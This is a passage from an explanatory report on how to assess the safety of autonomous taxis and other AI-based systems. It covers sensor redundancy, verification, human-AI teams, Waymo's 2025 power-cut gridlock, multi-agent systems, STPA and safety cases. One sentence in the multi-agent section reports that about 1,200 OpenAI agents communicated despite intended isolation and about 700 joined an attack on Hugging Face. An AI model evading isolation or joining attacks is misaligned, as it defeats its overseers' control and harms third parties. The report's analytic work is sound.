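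Other researchers are trying to move the guard into perception. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a separate perception path, possibly without AI, and monitors that check for unsafe performance and unusual situations. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the simplex pattern to perception and lets the learned part and the safety part work together. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can detect a solid object in the road without classifying it, so this approach is plausible for obstacles already in the taxi's path. It is less promising for a man at the kerb who may be about to cross, since a solid object there could also be a lamp post.

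### How much does redundancy help?

If no single perception system is good enough, engineers can install several and combine their outputs by majority vote. Suppose three systems each miss a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters, and the taxi brakes if at least two detect her. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least two systems miss her is 3p² − 2p³, where p is 0.001. This is about 3 in a million, more than 300 times lower than the chance with one system.

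If 1% of each channel's misses have a common cause that affects all three at once, such as low sun, this adds 0.01 × 0.001, or 10 in a million, which is more than three times the contribution from independent misses.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Missed pedestrians per million encounters | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | about 330 times |
| 0.1% | 4 | 250 times |
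| 1% | 13 | 77 times |
| 10% | 102 | 10 times |

Adding channels barely helps once common-cause failures dominate. Three identical copies of the detector would be little better than one, because all three would miss the same man in a long robe. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, reports that operating experience in nuclear power has shown software faults shared by every identical copy to be the main common-cause concern. The established defence is diversity, which for a taxi could mean a camera, a lidar and a radar, each with separately trained software.

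These sensors do partly different jobs. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers rather than by the number of sensors. If the camera can't detect people on an unlit street, the vote there succeeds only when both the lidar and the radar detect the pedestrian. The taxi then misses her about twice in 1,000 encounters, more often than with either sensor alone. A voting system that works well by day could therefore be a liability at night unless its rule changes.

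Combining the channels can also introduce new faults. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But the car's classification of her kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and other things, so its tracking software never determined where she was heading. They consider the car's method of combining sensors particularly poor. They say better methods are now in use, but nobody knows how to assure those either.

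### BMW's factor of 100

BMW used redundancy to reduce the testing it needed for Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. It is a Level 3 system, so the driver may look away from the road but must be ready to take over. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method used to develop the system and gain regulatory approval.

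In Werling and colleagues' introductory example, three sensors face the same 1,000 pedestrian encounters and miss none, one and two of them, respectively. Since the first sensor's true failure rate is unlikely to be exactly zero, they add one to each number of misses and two to the number of encounters, which gives failure probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the misses are independent and the car uses two-out-of-three voting, it would fail to brake in about 11 encounters in a million. To reach the same estimate by testing only the finished car, BMW would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure, 100 times as many as in the sensor test.

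The saving in trials is larger for stricter targets. In another example, a vehicle partly blocks the lane, and the target allows the car to fail to react only once in 2 million encounters. Testing the whole car would take about 2 million successful trials. By the same formula, about 2,450 trials, some 800 times fewer, would be enough if none of the three independent channels failed in any of them.

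This saving depends on the assumption of independence, and the tests are too short to check it. Suppose the three sensors in the first example share a blind spot that hides one pedestrian in 10,000. The car would then fail about ten times as often as predicted, but there is a 90% chance that the 1,000 encounters would not reveal the blind spot. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, BMW would need 300,000 encounters without a joint miss to be 95% confident that such misses happen less than once in 100,000. Checking independence by testing alone would therefore eliminate the saving.

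Werling and colleagues have other grounds for the assumption. The sensors work on different physical principles, and the engineers train each channel on separate data. The engineers also look for common causes of error. Radar and lidar, for example, can both struggle to distinguish a stationary object from its background, so the engineers estimate each sensor's performance separately for stationary objects. They also run track experiments that vary several conditions at once, and they keep even a weak influence in the model if it affects more than one channel.

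This deals with common causes that somebody has thought of. For the rest, an engineer could assume that some percentage of failures are shared, as in the table above. Werling and colleagues point out that this percentage is hard to estimate because failures are rare. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) offers a statistical model that allows for dependence between sensors, but warns that the approach is open to challenge if engineers overlook shared failure modes.

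BMW's design resembles simplex. One channel drives for comfort, and the car switches to a safe fallback path if at least two of the three separate sensor channels indicate that it has broken a safety limit. In the paper's example, neural networks do the tracking in all three sensor channels, so the safety check itself relies on learned components, and the safety argument relies partly on measured performance. This puts the design somewhere in the middle of Bloomfield and Rushby's spectrum. Werling and colleagues report that results in customers' cars are within expected norms, but they give no figures.

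The method can also show when to change the car's behavior instead of its sensors. In the blocked-lane example, which uses illustrative numbers, the simulated injury rate was about ten times the allowed rate. The analysis showed that most of the risk came from the car's speed, so the engineers limited how much faster it could drive than the traffic in the next lane. Testing the sensors alone would not have led to this change.

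### Proving that the loop is safe

Formal verification tries to rule out failure for every starting situation within stated limits. For a machine controlled by a neural network, the usual technique is to calculate reachable sets, which contain every state the machine could get into.

Suppose a network controls the taxi's brakes. The taxi is 38 to 40 metres from a stopped van and is driving at 13 to 14 metres per second. A verification tool first works out every output the network could give for inputs in these ranges. Say the network would always slow the taxi by between 6 and 7 metres per second every second. A tenth of a second later, the gap must be between 36.6 and 38.7 metres and the speed between 12.3 and 13.4 metres per second. The tool then repeats the calculation from these new ranges, one step at a time. If the taxi always stops before the gap reaches zero, the tool has proved that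 no starting point in the original ranges leads to a collision.

Both ranges grew by 5 to 10% in a single step, partly because the tool combines extremes that may never occur together. After many steps, the calculated set may include a collision that no real taxi could have. Engineers can divide the starting ranges into smaller pieces to get a tighter result, but the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of variables.

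The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to avoid other aircraft. Its original table of advice was too large for an aircraft's computer, so researchers compressed it into 45 small networks of 300 neurons each. Genin, Papusha and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* that Guy Katz and others verified about 50 safety properties of these networks. One was that the system gives no alert if the other aircraft is distant and much slower. But such a property covers a single decision, and Genin and colleagues list the cumulative effect of many decisions among the main difficulties. A drone advised to turn left and right in alternate seconds could fly straight into the other aircraft, even if each piece of advice was reasonable at the time. Later studies followed the whole loop of advice and aircraft movement, but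 only for selected encounters.

Cameras make the problem much harder, because no simple equation gives the image a camera will produce from a given position. TaxiNet, a research network from Boeing, estimates from camera images how far an aircraft is from the centre line of a runway. To verify a controller that uses such a network, a team at Stanford University trained another network to generate runway images from the aircraft's position and heading. The combined networks take only a few numbers as input and output a steering command, so a verification tool can handle them. The proof applies only to images the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover puddles or skid marks that the generator never produces.

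Competitions for verification tools give an idea of how large a problem the tools can handle. The yearly competition for single networks has included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but the tools only had to show that small changes to an image don't change its label. In ARCH-COMP, which includes closed loops, the problems have typically had a dozen or fewer variables and networks of a few hundred neurons. A loop of that size could represent the braking example, but not a city street as a camera records it.

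Bloomfield and Rushby add that the large networks in cars lack a formal specification, so even a faster verification tool would have no precise property to prove. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore uses verification to establish the safety limits and the fallback controller, and a simplex guard to enforce them on the road.

### Causal models of the world

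Every proof about a taxi in traffic needs a mathematical description of the traffic. A structural causal model can provide one that represents what causes what, not just which events tend to occur together. Each variable in the model, such as speed or braking distance, depends on its direct causes and on chance.

Rain, for example, both delays detection and makes the road slippery. Suppose it is raining in 10% of encounters. The taxi detects a pedestrian late in 1% of encounters in the rain and 0.1% in the dry, and the road is too slippery for a normal stop in 20% of encounters in the rain and 1% in the dry. An engineer who treats late detection and a slippery road as independent would expect both in 55 encounters per million. A model with rain as their common cause gives 209, nearly four times as many.

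Causal models can also predict the effect of a change, such as lowering the taxis' speed. If the taxis slow down in the rain but still crash more often than in dry weather, their records will show more crashes at low speed, and someone who looked only at the records might conclude that the taxis should drive faster. In a causal model, rain affects both speed and crashes, so an engineer can calculate what a lower speed would do in the same weather. When the streets change, engineers may be able to update one part of the model, such as the grip of the new road surface, and keep the rest. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) applies models of this kind to safety analysis.

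The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024 to combine mathematical world models with proofs. In outline, experts build a model of the setting with help from AI and specify which outcomes are acceptable. An AI then proposes a controller and a proof that the risk of an unacceptable outcome in the model stays below a limit. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a small conventional program can do it, and nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof. If this worked, it would offer a strong guarantee while still treating the AI as a black box. The programme draws on a broader research agenda called "Guaranteed Safe AI", whose proposals Bloomfield and Rushby regard as speculative.

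Their scepticism seems justified for open streets. If the model assumes that nothing on the pavement moves faster than 3 metres per second, the proof doesn't cover an electric scooter at 7. Engineers who are 99% sure that the model is right still have a 1% doubt about whether the proof applies, even if it shows that the risk is at most one in a billion. The approach should work better for a warehouse or a power grid, where the operator controls more of the surroundings and can measure the rest.

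A taxi can also check parts of its world model as it drives. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a perception system that predicts what its sensors should register next and treats a large error as a warning. For example, if the car ahead disappears from the images, a slower reasoning process could consider that a white truck, hard to see against the clouds, might be blocking the view, and the taxi could slow down. They expect only weak assurance for the learned parts, so they still want an emergency brake as a backup.

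A hazard missing from the list is harder to catch, because no prediction fails. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency services, which can happen without a collision or a faulty sensor. A guard verified to stop the taxi whenever the road ahead might not be clear would work as proved, but it might still leave the taxi blocking a fire engine.

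## What changes when people and other automated systems are part of the whole?

A driverless taxi that stops in front of a fire engine may stay there until a remote worker watching through its cameras intervenes or a firefighter climbs in and moves it. The safety of the service therefore also depends on those people, and on how many other taxis need them at the same moment.

### Does a person make the machine better?

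Experiments on people working with AI give a company little reason to expect that a remote worker and a taxi together will do at least as well as the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

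The average combines results that differ by task. In one set of experiments, people saw an AI's answer and then made the final choice. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%.

With the reviews, people seem to have been poor at choosing between their own answer and the AI's. If their errors and the AI's were independent, exactly one of them would be right about 48% of the reviews, and people would have had to choose the right answer in about 60% of those cases to reach 69% overall. Always accepting the AI's answer would have been right in 69% of those cases and raised the overall score to 73%. With the birds, by the same calculation, people chose the right answer in about 86% of such cases.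 Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some individual figures may be wrong. But the studies were almost entirely different from the earlier ones and showed the same pattern.

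Results were better in studies where people and AI handled separate parts of a task, although this is a correlation and may have other causes. It gives the taxi company a reason to doubt the value of having a worker approve decisions the car already makes well. A worker seems more likely to help by interpreting a police officer's hand signals, which the car might not understand.

People also change as they work with automated systems. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which software that highlights growths during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found one from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a separate study, doctors who had got used to such software found growths in 22.4% of patients when they worked without it, down from 28.4% before it was introduced. That study only compared two periods, so something else may have caused the drop. If the software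 did cause it, then in any design that relies on a person as the fallback, that person becomes less able to take over as the machine is used more.

Good results from the AI alone also don't show that people will do well with it. In a trial that Sánchez describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, which is no significant difference. The model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model and the cases were on paper, but the trial shows that people using a model can do much worse than the model does alone.

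### MASAI: a randomised trial of a whole clinical system

One way to avoid the problem is to test the people and the software together, without modelling how they interact. Swedish researchers did this for breast cancer screening in the MASAI trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

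The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, with the software's findings to help them.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening does not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 cancers against 93. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The upper end of the interval is an increase of 18%, so the procedure narrowly passed.

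ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports the result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. The trial doesn't establish a reduction, because the interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. It does establish that radiologists could do much less reading without a large increase in missed cancers. According to Sánchez, the reading workload fell by 44% and the number of cancers found at screening rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women.

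Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, or 6.4 caught for every 1.55 missed. Most of that rise comes from the extra cancers found at screening, some of which might never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

None of these results required anyone to know how accurate the software was alone, or how often radiologists followed its advice. Random assignment gave the researchers two groups that differed only by chance and by the procedure, so the difference in outcomes measures the effect of the procedure as a whole. This is a strong counterexample to the view that nobody can assess a system with people in it. It relied on conditions that a taxi fleet mostly lacks:

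| Condition | In MASAI | In the taxi fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Many separate units to assign at random | Tens of thousands of women in each group, whose results hardly affect one another | Taxis share junctions and remote staff, so the unit is the city, and there is only one |
| An accepted procedure to compare with | Two radiologists per mammogram | The same streets without the taxis, which nobody can observe at the same time |
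| An outcome that people can count | Interval cancers within two years | Collisions are countable, but there may be no complete record of blocked ambulances |
| Software that stays the same | One version of the program | An update every few weeks |
| A safe way to try it | A radiologist read every mammogram, and the researchers checked for harm after about 80,000 women | Bystanders bear part of the risk |

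Even for mammography, the result applies to a particular program in a particular place. MASAI used version 1.7 of the software, and its final results appeared almost five years after the first women joined. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares versions of a screening program on past mammograms. Version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 to 93.5%. With the newer version, more of these cancers would go to two radiologists. That may be an improvement, but MASAI didn't test the newer version.

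Moving software to a new clinic can have a similar effect. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography software in Britain's National Health Service. The software found more cancers than the first human reader on past mammograms. When it ran alongside normal screening at 12 sites, the new images differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold for flagging a cancer needed adjusting.

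A taxi company could use the method for narrower questions. For example, it could randomly pick days on which taxis must send a request to a remote worker before passing a broken traffic light, and compare how long the taxis block the road on those days and on others. A few months might be enough to measure the effect on ordinary delays, but the trial would include a citywide emergency only by chance.

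### A small dip that grows along a line of cars

Machines can also cause trouble for one another without any person involved. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance from the car in front. Suppose every car in a line on a motorway is using it, and the leading car briefly slows by 1 metre per second. If each follower slows by 1.1 times as much as the car ahead, the 20th follower slows by 1.1²⁰, or 6.7 metres per second (about 24 km/h). At a factor of 0.9, it would slow by only 0.12 metres per second. Someone who tested a single car would measure a slowdown of 1.1 metres per second instead of 1.0 and probably not see a problem.

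Engineers call a line of cars string stable if disturbances shrink as they travel back along it. Instability comes from how a follower reacts. When the leader slows, the follower keeps its old speed for a moment, so the gap becomes too short. To restore the gap, the follower has to go slower than the leader for a while, and the next car then reacts to this larger drop in speed.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers. They drove each behind a leading car that changed speed on a fixed schedule, and fitted a simple model to the follower's response:

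acceleration = k₁ × (actual gap − desired gap) + k₂ × (leader's speed − own speed)

The desired gap is a fixed distance plus the distance the car covers in t seconds. If the car reacts without delay, this equation implies that the line is string stable when k₁t² + 2k₂t is at least 2. For one of the models at its closest following setting, k₁ was 0.052, k₂ was 0.338 and t was 0.82 seconds, which gives 0.59. With the same k₁ and k₂, the car would need to follow about 2.5 seconds behind to reach 2. The real cars also react with a delay, which makes the line less stable. Gunter and colleagues included the delay in their analysis and found all seven models unstable at both the closest and the widest setting.

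Seven identical cars then followed in a line behind a leader that slowed from 50 to 44 mph. The 6 mph drop grew to 25 mph by the last car, increasing by an average factor of about 1.23 per car. This put the last car below the minimum speed for its cruise control, and the driver had to take over.

As far as is publicly known, cruise control of this generation runs on conventional control rules, not trained networks, so the growing dip comes from how the cars interact and not from machine learning. It is fairly easy to assess because each car responds only to the one ahead, and always in much the same way. Engineers measured one pair of cars, predicted that a line would be unstable, and confirmed this on the road. Here, engineers can predict how the whole will behave from its parts, once they have measured how one part responds to another.

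The size of the effect was harder to predict. In a simulation based on the tests with pairs, the last car slowed to just under 34 mph, but the real one dropped below 25 mph. The simulated factor was about 1.15 per car instead of 1.23, and the difference compounded over seven cars.

An unstable line amplifies only some disturbances, because the factor depends on how quickly the speed changes. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* that a moderately long line of unstable cars could still damp some disturbances. Human drivers cause traffic waves too, and may well do worse than these systems. A few well-designed cars can calm a whole line. If every fifth car had a factor of 0.6 and the others 1.1, each group of five would multiply the dip by 0.88, so it would gradually die out.

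### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Driverless taxis can affect one another even when they aren't driving close together, because they share a remote help centre. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's report of a public hearing the following March, states that more than 1,500 Waymo taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. Workers had to retrieve taxis by hand in at least 63 cases. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and taxis blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Crash rates don't measure delays like these, even when the rates are low.

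A few days after the power cut, Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the power cut. Their requests came in a burst that created a backlog, and in some cases the slow answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

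A hypothetical fleet shows how a sensible precaution can do this. Suppose 300 taxis share ten remote workers, who each answer one request a minute, so the centre can handle 600 an hour. On a normal day, each moving taxi asks for help once an hour, which makes 300 requests, and nobody waits long. Then the city loses power, and each moving taxi asks ten times an hour.

A taxi waiting for an answer makes no new requests, so the system settles when the moving taxis generate exactly 600 requests an hour, which takes only 60 taxis. The other 240 are standing still, and each request takes about 24 minutes. Every taxi is doing what its designers wanted, and a test of one taxi at one dark junction would have found no problem, because the answer would have come within about a minute.

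Experience with smaller power cuts would have been just as misleading. If only 20 of the 300 taxis are in the area without power, they make 200 requests an hour and the rest make 280, for a total of 480, which is within the centre's capacity. The company would have no reason from that experience to expect a larger power cut to bring most of the fleet to a halt.

Waymo's own account supports the claim that individually cautious requests overloaded a shared resource in San Francisco, and a company has little reason to invent a flaw in its own procedures. The transportation authority's report is weaker evidence than it seems, because on this point it repeats what Waymo told the hearing. It is much less clear how many of the 1,500 taxis stalled for this reason. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks,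 and a taxi that cannot reach the help centre may wait no matter how many people work there. Waymo mainly attributes the gridlock to the scale of the power cut and the number of dark traffic lights. At the hearing, it declined to give the ratio of remote workers to taxis or to say how long its cars had blocked traffic. An outsider would need both figures to work out how much the backlog of requests contributed.

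According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the taxis were also blocking others, so clearing a street might require moving them in a particular order. That is difficult if remote workers treat each car as a separate case. In the invented fleet, the centre could answer 600 requests an hour and still not clear a street if the taxi blocking the others was last in the request queue.

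### Groups of software agents

Software agents are programs in which a language model plans and carries out a task, for example by searching files or sending messages. Developers increasingly combine several agents, which affect one another more directly than taxis do because they read what the others write.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; later published in *Science Advances*) describes a simple game played by 24 AI agents. At each step, two of the agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. They gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last five rounds and had no information about a larger group. With three of the four language models the researchers tried, the whole group had settled on one letter by the 15th round.

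Any of the ten letters should have been equally likely to win, but some won far more often than others. For two of the four models, the researchers found no significant preference in the agents' first choices, so an initial preference for those letters does not seem to explain the imbalance. They then reduced the list to two letters and tracked the choices in each round. Agents almost always repeated their letter after a success and almost always switched after a failure. The imbalance appeared in the third round, when agents that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time.

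The individual agents did have a bias, but it appeared only after particular sequences of events. A tester could have found it in a single agent by trying every possible memory. With two letters and five remembered rounds, there are 1,024 possible memories. With ten letters there are 10 billion, and real agents remember far more than five letters. In practice, the easiest way to find such a bias is to run the group.

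*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares groups of agents with a single agent across 260 combinations of model, task and form of organisation, all with the same tools, instructions and computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a group with a coordinating agent did 80.8% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Adding agents tended to worsen results when a single agent could already complete more than about 45% of the tasks.

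The researchers also tracked how mistakes spread through the agents' step-by-step records. Errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results, compared with 4.4-fold under a coordinator. These figures exaggerate the practical difference, because failures on finished tasks grew only about 1.1-fold to 1.3-fold. The researchers could pick the best form of organisation from a task's features in 87% of new cases, but their model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance. The model is therefore more useful to a designer choosing between arrangements than to an assessor determining whether one is good enough.

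Cemri and colleagues annotated more than 1,600 records from seven popular frameworks for building groups of agents, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). They identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes and inadequate checking of results. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes 79% of the failures to specification and coordination rather than to the limits of the underlying model. That figure is a share of the failures, not a failure rate. The attribution is also debatable, since a more capable model might have noticed that its instructions were incomplete and asked about them.

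*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a group of agents may fail in different ways from its members, and that any agent needs retesting after an update. If a company combines agents from five suppliers and each supplier updates its agent monthly, the group changes every six days on average.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Together, the agents reached milestones that they could not have reached alone, so tests of single agents would have underestimated what the group could do.

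### STPA: looking for hazards in which nothing breaks

Engineers can look for such problems in advance with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. STPA treats safety as a matter of control. Analysts ask which instructions could be dangerous even if every part works, rather than which part might break.

They start with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or situations that could lead to those losses. For the fleet, a loss might be a patient dying because an ambulance arrives late. The corresponding hazard is taxis standing where they block emergency vehicles.

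The analysts next draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part and what information comes back. The planner in each taxi controls its steering and brakes. Remote workers send permissions to the taxi and receive its camera images. A fleet manager decides how many taxis are on the road and how many workers are on duty. The fire service can ask the fleet manager to keep taxis out of a street.

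They then take each instruction in the diagram and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the instruction "you may proceed", which a remote worker sends to a waiting taxi, the results might be:

| How the instruction could be unsafe | Example in the fleet |
|---|---|
| Nobody sends it | The taxi stays in the junction and blocks an ambulance |
| Someone sends it when it is dangerous | The taxi drives into the path of a fire engine that its cameras don't show |
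| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The answer takes 24 minutes, or the taxi at the back of a line gets permission before the one at the front |
| It ends too soon or stays in force too long | The taxi still acts on the permission after a police officer has started directing traffic |

Finally, the analysts work out how each of these could happen. An answer might take 24 minutes because too many taxis asked at once, because the phone network failed, or because workers answer requests in order of arrival and cannot see which taxi is blocking an ambulance. Each explanation leads to a requirement. For example, a taxi should wait at the side of the road rather than in the junction, and the fleet manager should stop sending out taxis when answers take longer than two minutes.

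STPA is well suited to the kind of failure that San Francisco experienced, but it doesn't estimate likelihood. The table lists a late answer and a permission that stays in force too long, and the method doesn't determine whether either happens every day or once a century. Analysts also can't be sure that the list is complete. If they leave the phone network out of the diagram, they may never think of its failure. The table is also easy to write after December 2025. A fairer test of STPA would be whether analysts working on a fleet in 2024 would have written the same rows, and how many harmless ones they would have added.

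### The Safer Complex Systems framework

An STPA diagram can include managers and regulators, but analysts have to think of adding them. The Safer Complex Systems framework prompts analysts to do this. Simon Burton, John McDermid and colleagues at the University of York developed the framework for Engineering X, a programme of the Royal Academy of Engineering and Lloyd's Register Foundation.

The framework has three layers. The technical layer covers the machines and the people who work directly with them. Above it is the management layer, which includes the organisations that run the parts and coordinate with one another. The top layer is governance, which includes laws, regulators and public expectations. In each layer, analysts look for causes of complexity, its consequences and the systemic failures that could follow. They also look for circumstances that make matters worse, and for controls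 that people could apply during design or operation.

In San Francisco, the taxis' requests for confirmation belong to the technical layer. One cause of complexity was that the traffic lights and the phone networks both depended on the electricity supply, so one fire affected both the streets and the taxis' link to the help centre. In the management layer, Waymo had kept a procedure from its early days while its fleet grew. According to the transportation authority's report, city officials once waited almost an hour for Waymo to respond, and both sides agreed that the company relied too much on firefighters and police to move its cars. In the governance layer, elected supervisors asked how many remote workers there were per taxi and didn't get an answer.

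This widens the choice of remedies. Waymo says it is changing its software to give cars information about power cuts and let them cross dark junctions more decisively, which is a control in design. Suspending the service, as Waymo eventually did that day, is a control in operation. An agreement on who moves a stalled taxi, and how fast, would belong to management and governance, and improving the pedestrian detector or the planner could not replace it.

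Like STPA, the framework helps people find possible causes and controls but does not estimate how likely those causes are. It is less precise than STPA because it has no equivalent of the four questions about each instruction, so two teams could use it on the same fleet and produce quite different lists. It is probably most useful at the start, for deciding which organisations and dependencies a more detailed analysis should include.

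### Simulating the fleet and the city

In an agent-based simulation, engineers write rules for each taxi, driver, pedestrian and remote worker, and a computer calculates what happens when thousands of them interact. (An "agent" here is any simulated participant, with or without a language model.) If taxis must wait for a remote worker's permission and each worker can give only one answer a minute, a traffic jam appears even though nobody wrote a rule for one.

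This can reveal hazards that people working through a diagram would miss and show how large a disturbance the fleet can absorb. In the invented fleet, each taxi in a dark area sends ten help requests an hour, and each of the others sends one. The centre reaches its limit of 600 requests an hour when about 33 of the 300 taxis are in the dark area. A company that knew this figure could hire more workers or let taxis cross dark junctions without requesting help.

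The figure is only as accurate as the assumptions behind it. If taxis in the dark area actually send five requests an hour, the limit rises to 75 taxis, and if they send 20, it falls to about 16. The cruise control tests give reason for caution, since a simulation that fitted pairs of cars well still underestimated the disturbance in a line of eight. People are even harder to simulate accurately than cars, because drivers at a dark junction may wave each other through, follow the car ahead or ignore the rules.

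Engineers can check some of the rules directly. On a quiet night, the company could send the help centre 1,000 requests in an hour from parked taxis and time the answers. It could also switch off the traffic lights at a test track and count how often its cars ask for help. Neither test requires a real emergency, and together they would replace the example's two most important guesses with measurements.

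The simulation can't show how often the fleet will face such an emergency. If the fleet jams in 9,000 of 10,000 runs with a large power cut, that is a 90% chance of a jam if such a cut happens. The yearly risk also depends on the number of large power cuts per year, which has to come from outside the model and be multiplied by that 90%. If the city's records show two in 20 years, the best estimate is one every ten years, but the 95% interval runs from about one every three years to one every 80.

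## What does a safety case establish, and where does it stop?

Test results, crash records, guards and hazard analyses each support a different claim about the taxi. Somebody still has to decide whether all this evidence together justifies putting it on the street, and engineers usually set out the reasoning for that decision in a safety case. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) ties such a case to a particular use in a particular setting.

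*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. A regulator would set goals, and the company, which knew its own plant best, would show how it met them. Other British industries followed after their own disasters, including offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire.

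### A short case for the taxi

A real safety case can run to hundreds of pages. An invented one for the taxi might start like this:

| Part of the case | Entry |
|---|---|
| Top claim | For the next six months, the taxi is safe enough to carry passengers without a driver |
| Context | Streets inside the ring road, up to 50 km/h, dry or light rain, current software. "Safe enough" means at most one collision per 3.85 million km, and emergency vehicles almost never held up for more than two minutes |
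| Sub-claim A | In these conditions, the taxi avoids collisions |
| Evidence for A | Test results for the detector, a proof that the emergency brake acts in time, and closed-loop tests of every hazardous scenario on the engineers' list |
| Sub-claim B | If the conditions change, for example because fog forms, the taxi detects this and stops at the side of the road |
| Evidence for B | Track tests in artificial fog and with disconnected sensors |
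| Sub-claim C | A taxi that gets stuck in traffic receives help within two minutes |
| Evidence for C | Logs of 10,000 requests to remote workers, who answered 99.8% of them within two minutes |

The engineers also have to explain why A, B and C together are enough. The taxi is always either inside its stated conditions, which A covers, or outside them, which B covers. C deals with a side effect of stopping. Hawkins and colleagues similarly divide their top-level argument into operation inside and outside the intended setting.

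Suppose an assessor points out that all 10,000 requests came on ordinary days, a few at a time. In the invented power cut described earlier, each answer took about 24 minutes. The logs are still accurate, but they no longer support sub-claim C, and logs from another 10,000 ordinary requests wouldn't help.

The engineers could respond by testing the help centre with a burst of requests or by limiting the number of taxis. They could also let the taxis cross dark junctions without asking, but then they would need new evidence for sub-claim A, because the taxis would make decisions that a person used to check. A safety case is useful because it lets a reader find the step that an objection undermines and the claims that depend on that step, but it adds no new facts about the taxi.

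### SACE: eight stages for one autonomous system

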